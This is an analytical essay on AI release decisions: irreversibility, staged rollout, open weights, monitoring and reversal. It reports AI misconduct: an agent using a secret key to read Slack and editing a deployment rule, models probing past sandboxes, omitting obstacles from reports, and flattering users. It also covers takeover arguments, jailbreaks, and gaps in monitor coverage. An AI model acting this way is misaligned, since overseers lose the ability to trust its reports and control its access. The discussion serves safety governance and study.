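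Delaying deployment can cause irreversible harm, since a patient who dies while a useful medical system is under review cannot benefit from its approval. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction, so he offers two narrower, more useful meanings. A decision may be irreversible because it removes options that people would want once they knew more, or because it destroys something distinctive, such as a species, for which other goods are no real substitute. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) advises regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm to pay to keep the option of preventing it later, while remembering that any choice they make may cause irreversible harm.

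Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that considers only the risks of acting, but the burden of proof can still depend on what is at stake. If a developer can quickly notice and reverse a fault, the lack of good evidence of serious harm may be enough to allow release. For a permanent harm to people who never agreed to the risk, it makes more sense to require the developer to show that the system is safe, since it profits from the release and knows the system best. The imaginary biology company accepted that burden when it promised to treat an inconclusive trial as a failure. The standard still has to be one that a safe system could meet, because otherwise it would amount to a ban.

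### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how much a delay can be worth when people can either develop land now or preserve it until they know more. The OECD gives three conditions for a delay to have this value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and the chance to learn by waiting.

Suppose an AI system yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but has a 5% chance of being harmful, in which case releasing it causes a permanent loss of L. If the developer releases it now, the expected value is 2 − 0.05L. If the developer waits one period and learns for certain whether the system is harmful, it gives up the first period's benefit and releases the system only if it is harmless, so the expected value is 0.95. Waiting is better when L is greater than 21, because 2 − 0.05L is then less than 0.95.

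This calculation assumes the developer learns the truth. Suppose instead that the tests run during the wait catch only some harmful systems, and the developer releases anything that passes. The table shows the expected value of each choice. Never releasing the system is always worth 0.

| Permanent loss L | Release now | Wait, test catches all harmful systems | Wait, test catches 80% | Wait, test catches half |
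|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| 60 | −1.00 | 0.95 | 0.36 | −0.53 |
| 100 | −3.00 | 0.95 | −0.04 | −1.53 |

Delaying release helps only if the test run during the delay catches enough harmful systems. With a test that catches 80% of them, waiting is the best choice when the loss L is between 26 and 96. Above 96, the developer should not release the system even after a clean result. With a test that catches only half, the developer does better to release the system at once or drop it, whatever L is. The same is true if waiting teaches the developer nothing, in which case the developer should release the system if L is below 40 and drop it if L is above 40.

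If the developer can reverse most of the harm, it has much less reason to wait. Suppose it can withdraw a harmful system after one period and undo nine-tenths of the damage. Releasing now is then worth 1.95 − 0.005L, and waiting is better only when L exceeds 200. This assumes the developer notices the harm in time and that withdrawal is still practical. As Collingridge warned, people come to depend on a technology, so a harm that was reversible in the first month may not be reversible after a year.

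Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain a common mistake in such calculations. At a loss of 30, an analyst who ignores the developer's chance to learn would compare 0.50 for releasing now with 0 for never releasing, and would release. Counting the chance to learn raises the value of holding back from 0 to 0.95. Economists call this increase the quasi-option value. It corrects a faulty analysis, so an analyst who has already compared all the choices properly should not add it again. It also does not always justify delay, since at a loss of 10 the developer should still release now.

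Fisher and Hanemann also consider information that people can get only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill a few wells to find out whether there is any oil, which is a reason to do some drilling. How much to drill depends on how small a trial would reveal the answer. If 1% of users are enough to show whether an AI system is harmful, and the harm grows with the number of users, a trial release remains worthwhile up to a loss of 1,920, while a full release stops being worthwhile at 40. If one user could cause the whole loss, for example by using the system to start an epidemic, limiting the number of users does not reduce the possible loss. Fisher and Hanemann add that people can often get the answer from separate research without going ahead.

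The example treats an expected loss the same as a certain one, but most people do not. Sunstein notes that most people would accept a sure loss of $20 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. A society with similar preferences would start waiting at a loss below 21. The example also assumes that people can measure L in the same units as the benefits, which is difficult for the loss of a species and even harder for human extinction.

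### The argument that there is only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that AI much more capable than people would be the extreme case. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an online discussion of their 2025 book, reproduces a detailed statement of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into Before, when no AI could kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when an AI would succeed if it tried. They argue that developers' methods have to work After but can only be tested Before.

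Yudkowsky and Soares compare testing an AI before it is able to take over to testing Bob, a co-worker whom somebody wants to make dictator of a country, by first making him mock dictator of a town. This is not a good test, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Similarly, an AI that knows it cannot win has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it has a real chance to take over, and study what it does. But they would need one theory of how its mind works to know whether it had been fooled, and another of how that mind will change as it becomes more capable. Nobody could test those theories fully until an AI was able to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes get something right on the first try, as with space probes, but say that those engineers understood their machines far better than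 anyone understands AI.

In the two-period example, this is the case where L is immense and the test misses too much. Neither an immediate release nor a short delay makes sense, and developers should stop advancing the frontier until someone has a much better way to tell whether a system is safe.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, replies in the same discussion that there will be many Bobs. He expects each generation of AI to get slightly more responsibility than the last, as when an intern becomes a junior employee and then a manager. He finds it very unlikely that they would all seem helpful until the last one takes over, because they would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. He thinks there will instead be a series of increasingly large failures that researchers can learn from. He also accepts that people might explain each failure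 away, in which case humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

Other participants doubt that the failures will be so visible. One supposes that AIs above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, and that takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the AIs that are bad at hiding, which may differ in important ways from the good ones. Another expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero as models get better at recognising tests, and developers to mistake this for progress. The tests of Astra already raise this doubt. Barak agrees that hidden intentions are among the harder things to study, but thinks researchers can still learn from current models, even if they learn that the problem is getting worse.

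Barak does not believe that a method for aligning AI can work one day and fail completely after one short training run. Such a failure would be evidence against his view, as would a very large failure with no smaller ones before it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which fits his prediction that serious failures will appear well before a catastrophe. The break-in does not show that what OpenAI learned from it would work on an AI capable of taking over.

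It is harder to say what would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because no evidence from Before can settle what happens After. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), makes the same complaint in its title. A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

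Two people in the discussion who share much of the book's pessimism named evidence that would make them less pessimistic. One would be more hopeful if current models almost never failed safety tests they were capable of passing, or if researchers fully understood GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model by today's standards, but said neither would probably change their overall view. The other, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, would expect several chances to learn if AIs repeatedly seized control of a company's data centre and were caught before any could take over permanently, but he thinks progress will be too fast for that.

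### Slow diffusion, gradual release or a slower frontier

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a single failure will ever be decisive. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because businesses, laws and habits had to change first. Organisations are slowest to adopt a technology where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to correct it. Like Wildavsky, they favour resilience. For example, they would rather have email filters stop fraudulent messages than rely on models refusing to write them, because a model often cannot distinguish such messages from ordinary marketing.

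Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that require many organisations to hand over control to AI. It is weaker for an epidemic, which one person could start without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. The argument would lose support if hospitals, banks or armies gave new models unsupervised control of important decisions within months, or if a few people used AI to cause widespread harm before anyone could build a defence.

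AI companies have a different argument for going ahead. OpenAI has said since at least 2023 that releasing gradually more capable systems gives society time to adapt and teaches the developer things it cannot learn in a laboratory. Like the oil company's reason for drilling, this argument fails for a particular fault if tests with volunteers would have revealed it, or if even a small release could cause the whole loss. Learning also does not justify exposing people to the risk if a company could have found most of its models' serious faults before release, or if it keeps releasing models with faults it already knew about.

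People who want to slow frontier AI development argue that learning takes time. Forethought, a research organisation, warns in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if AI speeds up technological change enough, there will be no time for slow trial and error. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for companies to coordinate on how fast they advance. His proposal is much milder than that of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want development to stop. In the two-period example, either proposal is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to improve the tests or the safeguards. If researchers came out of a slowdown no better at detecting dangerous systems, or if less careful developers had used it to take the lead, that would be evidence against slowing down.

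### Publishing a model's weights

Open-weight release is the clearest irreversible decision that AI developers now make. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, copy and change them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that such models come with "no undo button". A company can monitor, filter or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot do this with copies that other people hold.

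Users can also remove the model's own safeguards. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little more on new data, can stop it from refusing dangerous requests and costs little. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident, and standard evaluations often miss the change. A licence offers little protection, since people can ignore it. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

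A developer therefore needs evidence about both the version of the model it plans to publish and the most harmful version that other people could make from it. The biology company's filter would be irrelevant, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the filter. Özcan and colleagues want developers to test models against specific threats before publishing weights, and to publish them only with credible evidence that they can reduce the risks. They suggest safety cases as one way to present that evidence.

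OpenAI delayed an open-weight model in July 2025, citing safety concerns, and released it in August. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and reported that even this copy did not reach its "High" threshold. This is a much stricter test than checking whether the original model refuses. But the model will remain available while attackers' methods improve, so a result just below the threshold would not be enough.

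Özcan and colleagues also propose options between keeping a model closed and releasing it openly. Developers could give a risky model only to vetted researchers, as UK Biobank does with health data, or let people experiment with it without handing over the weights. The first option depends on nobody leaking the weights. Safeguards that resist fine-tuning might eventually make wider release safer, but they are at an early stage.

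Supporters of open weights argue that outside scrutiny finds safety problems more thoroughly than a company's own tests. Anyone can check the developer's claims on the model itself, without asking permission or worrying that the company will withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Open models also let people build on advanced AI without paying to train it. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. Özcan and colleagues caution that there is still little direct evidence of how much open-weight models contribute to the economy.

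Scrutiny is most valuable for faults that the developer can fix in the next version. If an outsider discovers that a released model can help somebody make a weapon, the developer can warn people, but it cannot repair or recall the copies they already have. Giving vetted outsiders access before release would provide some of the same scrutiny while the developer can still decide to withhold the model, although the developer would then choose its own critics.

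Another defence of releasing an open model is that it adds little risk if similar ones are already available. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. By July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was ahead of Anthropic's closed Opus 4 on general benchmarks, even though Anthropic had flagged Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk. General benchmarks do not measure how much a model helps with weapons, so a developer who uses this defence has to compare the models on that dangerous ability. The first developer to publish a model with the ability cannot use this defence, and therefore needs the strongest evidence.

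## Releasing in stages

Publishing a model's weights releases it to everyone at once. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can give people access gradually, as the email company did with its 500 customers, and decide after each group whether to admit the next. The usual order is the developer's own staff, then selected testers, then a limited number of customers, and finally anyone who signs up.

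| Stage | Who bears the risk | What the developer can learn | Evidence for moving on | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff, and outsiders whose computers the model can reach | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | Serious faults fixed, and a monitor that catches planted ones | The developer's safety and security teams |
| Selected testers | Mainly the testers | How much effort it takes to break the safeguards | Skilled attackers fail within a stated budget | The developer's managers, after hearing from the testers |
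| Limited customers | Customers and the people they deal with | Faults in ordinary work, and false alarms | Enough logged uses with an acceptable failure rate | The developer, or each customer for its own use |
| General access | Everyone, including people who never use the model | Rare faults, new uses and slow effects | The same evidence, kept up to date | The developer, and in some places a regulator |

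### What each stage can show

Internal use is a stage of release, although outsiders cannot see it. OpenAI's Astra model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for an initial period before making it widely available inside the company as a coding agent. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an automated monitor at this stage pages the safety, security and research teams if it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks.

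A developer can learn from its own staff's tasks what to watch for when customers get the model. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' past coding tasks, one employee had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret key and used it to read the company's Slack messages. In another case, a rule allowed only code from the main branch to go live, and Astra changed the rule. OpenAI based its monitor for outside users on its internal monitor. But OpenAI warns that the replay is a poor measure of risk outside the company, where people use the model for different things.

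Selected testers deliberately look for weaknesses. Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards through an interface that showed which layer had blocked a request. None found a jailbreak (an input that gets around the safeguards) that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The security company Irregular instead measured Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges but none of the seven hardest, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

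Customers are the first to depend on the model for real work, and they find out how often the safeguards interfere with it. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to hacking. A developer can correct this more easily with a few hundred customers than with millions.

A developer usually sees less of how its system is used as it gives more people access. For example, OpenAI's monitor cannot automatically pause some API requests because nothing links them into a single conversation. A developer that plans to learn from general access therefore has to check first that it will be able to see the failures.

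### How large a stage has to be

Suppose the email agent has a fault that occurs once in 100,000 tasks. The chance that it appears at least once in n tasks is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n. The company's 500 customers generate 20,000 tasks a day, so a one-day stage has only about an 18% chance of showing the fault, while a 15-day stage, with 300,000 tasks, has about a 95% chance. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks had about a 42% chance of showing a fault this rare.

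The company also has to recognise the fault when it appears. If it notices only half of the failures, it needs 600,000 uses, or 30 days, for the same 95%. The agent will fail about six times on average during those 30 days, so the company has to be able to accept that many failures of this kind.

The company must then decide how much larger the next stage should be. By the rule of three, n uses without a failure put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. The company should therefore expect at most about 30 failures if the next stage has ten times as many uses, and at most about 3,000 if it has a thousand times as many. The size of the jump matters more than the size of the last stage. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, somebody with no prior opinion should see only a one in eleven chance that a stage ten times as large will also be free of failures.

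These calculations are based on the number of uses, but some harms depend on how long a person uses the model. A popular model can be used 300,000 times within minutes, and we can't learn from those uses how six months of daily conversation affects a lonely person.

### The comparison with drug trials

Medicine has the best-known system of stages. A new drug typically goes first to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose, and then to up to several hundred patients. The third phase usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it, and doctors continue to report side effects afterwards.

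Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore. They want trials of AI's effects on mental health with a "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". The comparison works well for mental health because the harm falls on the users themselves, develops slowly and is hard to detect without a control group. It works less well for hacking or weapons, where the victims are other people and an attacker looks for the fault on purpose.

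Releasing a model in stages differs from a drug trial mainly because the model and its uses keep changing, while the drug on sale ten years later is the one patients took in the trial. Doctors also find new uses for old drugs, but they cannot give a drug new tools or permission to act alone. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September 2026, and by 29 September it had added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A few weeks of chats and coding tasks would be weak evidence about how such agents behave.

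A developer therefore needs a rule for which changes send a system back to an earlier stage. A model with new weights could start again with the developer's own staff. The same model with new permissions could go back to a limited group of customers, and a new filter could go to the testers who attacked the old one.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full version in November. OpenAI and outside researchers used the time to study misuse and ways to detect machine-written text, and the company reported no strong evidence of misuse.

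Each stage released a larger version of the model, which anyone could download immediately. OpenAI could withhold the next version but couldn't recall those it had already released. It also didn't fully control the timing, because two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full version in August. Some researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger. The lack of misuse didn't show whether they were right, because people would expect it whether the caution had worked or been unnecessary.

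### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It acted without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous, as Anthropic had done when its biology tests were ambiguous.

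By 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. A significant number of Astra projects were still on hold, and safety research had priority in moving to the more secure environments. On 28 August the company restarted the large training run it had held back longest.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the "Critical" threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. It had also combined several unknown flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would not say when the broad release would come.

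Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and said that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it "over the coming days". Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra for paid ChatGPT users*, names the design company Canva among those that had access before the launch.

OpenAI planned to release Astra's hacking ability separately from the rest of the model, and more slowly. A small group of testers would get it first, followed by vetted defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack when users had standard access, and 92% when they had Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a broader test of advanced hacking. These access tiers let most people use the model for ordinary work while OpenAI learns about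 its hacking ability from fewer users. They work only if people on the lower tier cannot bypass its limits to get what the higher tier allows. Astra itself refused 91.5% of the hostile hacking prompts in a fixed test, so other safeguards have to stop the rest.

The longest delay came before general customers had the model, while OpenAI improved its internal controls. The limited-customer stage looks much weaker. A few days may be enough to collect 300,000 uses, but not to investigate the results or notice effects that appear slowly. OpenAI also announced the wider release together with the narrow one, so general access would follow unless something went wrong.

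Other companies divide their releases differently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. A developer learns little about the less restricted version from experience with the more restricted one, because the safeguards block the behaviour the developer would most need to observe. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to the whole model.

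### What changed by November

OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI stopped the model at the internal stage, which is good evidence that this stage can change a decision about release.

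GPT-6.2 followed on 17 November in two versions, Astra and the cheaper, everyday Sol. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), ChatGPT subscribers on several paid plans had access from the first day. Both versions reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. On OpenAI's test with recently disclosed browser flaws, the new Sol succeeded in 50.5% of attempts. Of the September versions, which were eight weeks older, Sol had succeeded in 5.5% and Astra, for which OpenAI had slowed its work in August, in 31.5%.

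As well as relying on Astra's record, OpenAI tested the new models' behaviour, improved isolation and built Control Room, a central system that can stop a model's tasks, before expanding internal use. It also tightened the default limits on hacking, which also hindered some legitimate security work. In its tests, both models were more likely than September's Astra to leave out obstacles when reporting on their work, and early versions resisted jailbreaks less well. OpenAI adjusted the refusals and was still investigating the omissions when it released the models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly, but argues that similar alignment scores for a more capable model mean that safety is falling behind.

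One defense of the faster release is that OpenAI now had eleven weeks of experience with a similar model and its safeguards. The danger is that a company might make the same argument after every uneventful release, each time for a more capable model.

### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the rockets' joints could fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

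The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and called what she found the normalisation of deviance. An organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions people regard the practice as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts how engineers had openly recorded damage to the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back, people took this as a sign that the damage was acceptable. The schedule had slipped several times, and by 1986 anyone who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe. The managers sincerely believed that it was safe.

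Shuttles had flown 24 times before, but even 24 perfect flights would be compatible with losing a shuttle on about one flight in nine. The damaged seals on these flights were a warning, and none of the flights had taken place in such cold weather. The engineers were being asked to treat success in warmer weather as proof that this launch would be safe.

Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. When a company deploys a model without incident, it takes this as support for both the model and the tests it passed, so it starts out less suspicious of the next, more capable model. They also attribute drift to competition, which makes safety work look like an obstacle, to the division of labour, which keeps warnings from the people who decide, and to outside oversight losing its independence.

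The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them well. Such cases show how drift can lead to disaster but not how often it does, since nobody investigates the organisations that drifted without a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this. They also concede that AI companies are more aware of the danger than NASA was, and that revisions of safety policies could equally be a sign of companies learning.

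They suggest telling the two apart by what prompts companies to change their rules. Changes that follow new safety information would point to learning, while loosening rules after competitors' moves would point to deviance becoming normal. By this measure the record is mixed. OpenAI tightened its controls in August after a break-in and worrying test results, which looks like learning. Anthropic cited the competitive climate, among other reasons, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

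### Requiring evidence for each advance

Barkett and colleagues propose that a developer should advance to the next stage only with affirmative evidence of safety, and that whoever can halt a release should be independent of whoever wants to ship it. Earlier deployments would count as precedent but not proof. Managers would have to answer safety objections in writing, and before a launch, staff would describe a plausible chain of decisions that could lead to failure.

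Suppose the email company plans to expand to 10,000 customers on Monday unless somebody reports a fault. If its logging system breaks on Friday, there will be no reports, and the expansion will go ahead. Under the stricter rule, the company would expand only after it had logged 300,000 tasks with an acceptable number of failures and its monitor had caught most of the faults that staff planted. A broken logging system would then stop the expansion.

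Releasing in stages delays wider access. A 15-day stage would have taken up a fifth of the 75 days between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Rare faults take much longer to find. The email company would need 30 million uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10 million uses, and its 500 customers would take more than four years to generate that many. Developers can't realistically wait that long before expanding, so they need other protection against rare and catastrophic faults, such as a tested filter.

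OpenAI argues that defenders need AI hacking tools early so they can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. That is a good reason to give some people early access, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone. When a vetted defender finds a flaw and the software's maintainer repairs it, everyone who installs the repair benefits. In medicine and education, by contrast, a patient or student who has to wait usually gets no benefit from someone else's access.

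Early access also gives the chosen organisations an advantage. A large company can work with a new model while smaller rivals wait, and a developer may prefer customers who will praise the product. Choosing participants this way also biases the evidence, because organisations with skilled staff and good security will probably have fewer accidents than a small clinic, and customers who want to be invited again may be slow to complain. OpenAI lets organisations and individuals apply for its security programme, but checks applicants and limits access in countries it considers high-risk.

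Campbell's idea of choosing by lot would help with ordinary uses. The email company could invite applications, make sure that small firms and inexperienced users applied, and draw the first 500 users at random. Nobody could buy a place, and the applicants who weren't drawn would serve as a control group. For dangerous abilities, the developer would have to vet applicants before the draw, and an outsider could check whether it had rejected anyone for being a competitor or a critic.

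## Monitoring and reversing a deployment

Drawing customers at random makes a stage more informative, but the company still has to notice problems and be able to undo them. This work is a cycle in which the company detects a sign of a problem, diagnoses it, decides how to respond, makes a reversal or repair, retests the system, and returns it to use. The email company went through this cycle once, after finding 90 stray messages in ten days and tracing most of them to calendar invitations.

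The harm continues until the reversal or repair takes effect. The agent wrote about nine bad messages a day, so if the company took two days to notice, one to decide and one to switch everybody back, about 36 bad messages would go out. With ten million customers, the same four days would produce about 720,000. Reversal is usually faster than repair because the company can return to the old version before it knows what is wrong with the new one, then diagnose the problem while nobody is exposed to it.

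### What a developer can see

After release, a developer learns about faults from users' ratings and complaints, its own logs, automated monitors, and outsiders who write in. Ratings show what users like, so they miss harm to other people and any harm that users enjoy. Logs contain much more information, but a person or an automated system has to read them.

OpenAI now has software do most of this reading. In August 2026, it described small classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators. These examine the model's reasoning and actions, and also the whole sequence of events, because a persistent agent can break a rule through many small steps. OpenAI had reported in July that its earlier models stopped when they met a barrier, while a new one often kept trying, and looked for ways to act outside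 its sandbox (an isolated test environment). If the monitor on customers' use of Astra interrupts a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before continuing. If it interrupts a task that runs through another company's software, the task stops.

A monitor can catch violations only in the activity it covers. Until August, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run or test in which a model used tools. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR estimated that 75% to 94% of the company's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring. At 75%, a monitor that caught 90% of the violations in the traffic it covered would catch about two thirds of all violations, or fewer if agents misbehaved more often in unmonitored traffic.

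Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. The developer needs a record of what happened to investigate a fault, but many business customers do not want it to keep one. Anthropic required customers of its Claude Fable 5 model to let it store their data for 30 days so it could study attempts to break the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers". Thirty days is probably long enough to reconstruct an attack, but not to trace a harm that takes six months to appear.

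A developer that releases a model's weights has no logs of what other people do with their copies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, delayed its open-weight model in 2025 because the company could not take the model back after release, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*, a Russian news report.

### Setting the trigger before the release

A company can act on a warning sign sooner if it has already decided what counts as one. The email company claimed fewer than one bad message in 10,000 tasks, and its 500 customers run 20,000 tasks a day, so it should see fewer than two bad messages a day on average. Suppose it promises to roll back whenever it finds four in a day. An agent that only just meets the claim would still cause a false alarm about one day in seven, and the staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If the threshold were seven, the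 same agent would cause a false alarm about once in 220 days. The faulty agent, which averages nine bad messages a day, would have a 79% chance of reaching that threshold on the first day and a 96% chance of reaching it within two days.

Few people would choose seven during a crisis, because by then the company has customers and a sales forecast, and someone can always suggest waiting another day for better data. Campbell's trapped administrators were in this position. Under OpenAI's rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. This addresses the same problem, because staff who are still uncertain should pause instead of waiting for better data.

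However, a numerical trigger covers only harms that someone thought to measure, so a company also needs a person with the authority to stop a release on judgement alone. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows what can happen when judgement and measurements conflict.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

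OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI alone decided to withdraw the faulty version, and it never released that version again.

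OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains frankly why nobody stopped the update earlier. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. Managers released the update because they gave the good results more weight than a few testers' unease.

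OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating, so adding more users would only have confirmed that people liked the model.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy to its tests. It promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good, and to consider an extra testing stage with volunteers who want to give feedback. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle. These promises correct how OpenAI decides whether to launch, as well as the model itself. The promise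 to block launches is hard to check, though, because when a launch goes ahead, outsiders rarely hear about any doubts the testers had beforehand.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The GPT-4o rollback caused OpenAI little disruption, since users still had a model they knew. Anthropic faced a much more disruptive reversal in June 2026, imposed by the American government. The company had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for selected defenders. Three days later, the government ordered it to bar every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

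A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, the order contained no details of the government's concern, and it apparently did not include conditions for getting the models back.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Users got Fable 5 back the next day, which is why *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome "a fragile truce".

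Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if a narrow way around the safeguards were enough to justify a recall, nobody could release a frontier model, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. The argument is persuasive against that rule but weaker against a short suspension to find out how serious the gap is, since on 12 June the government could not yet know what Anthropic's later tests would show. But such a suspension needs a stated question and a date for answering it, and this one seems to have had neither.

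Anthropic is now drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. The Amazon technique would have scored low on at least the first criterion. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banks. Waiting until then to begin countermeasures would be far too late, so the scale will be useful only if its highest class also includes attacks that nobody has carried out yet.

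### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

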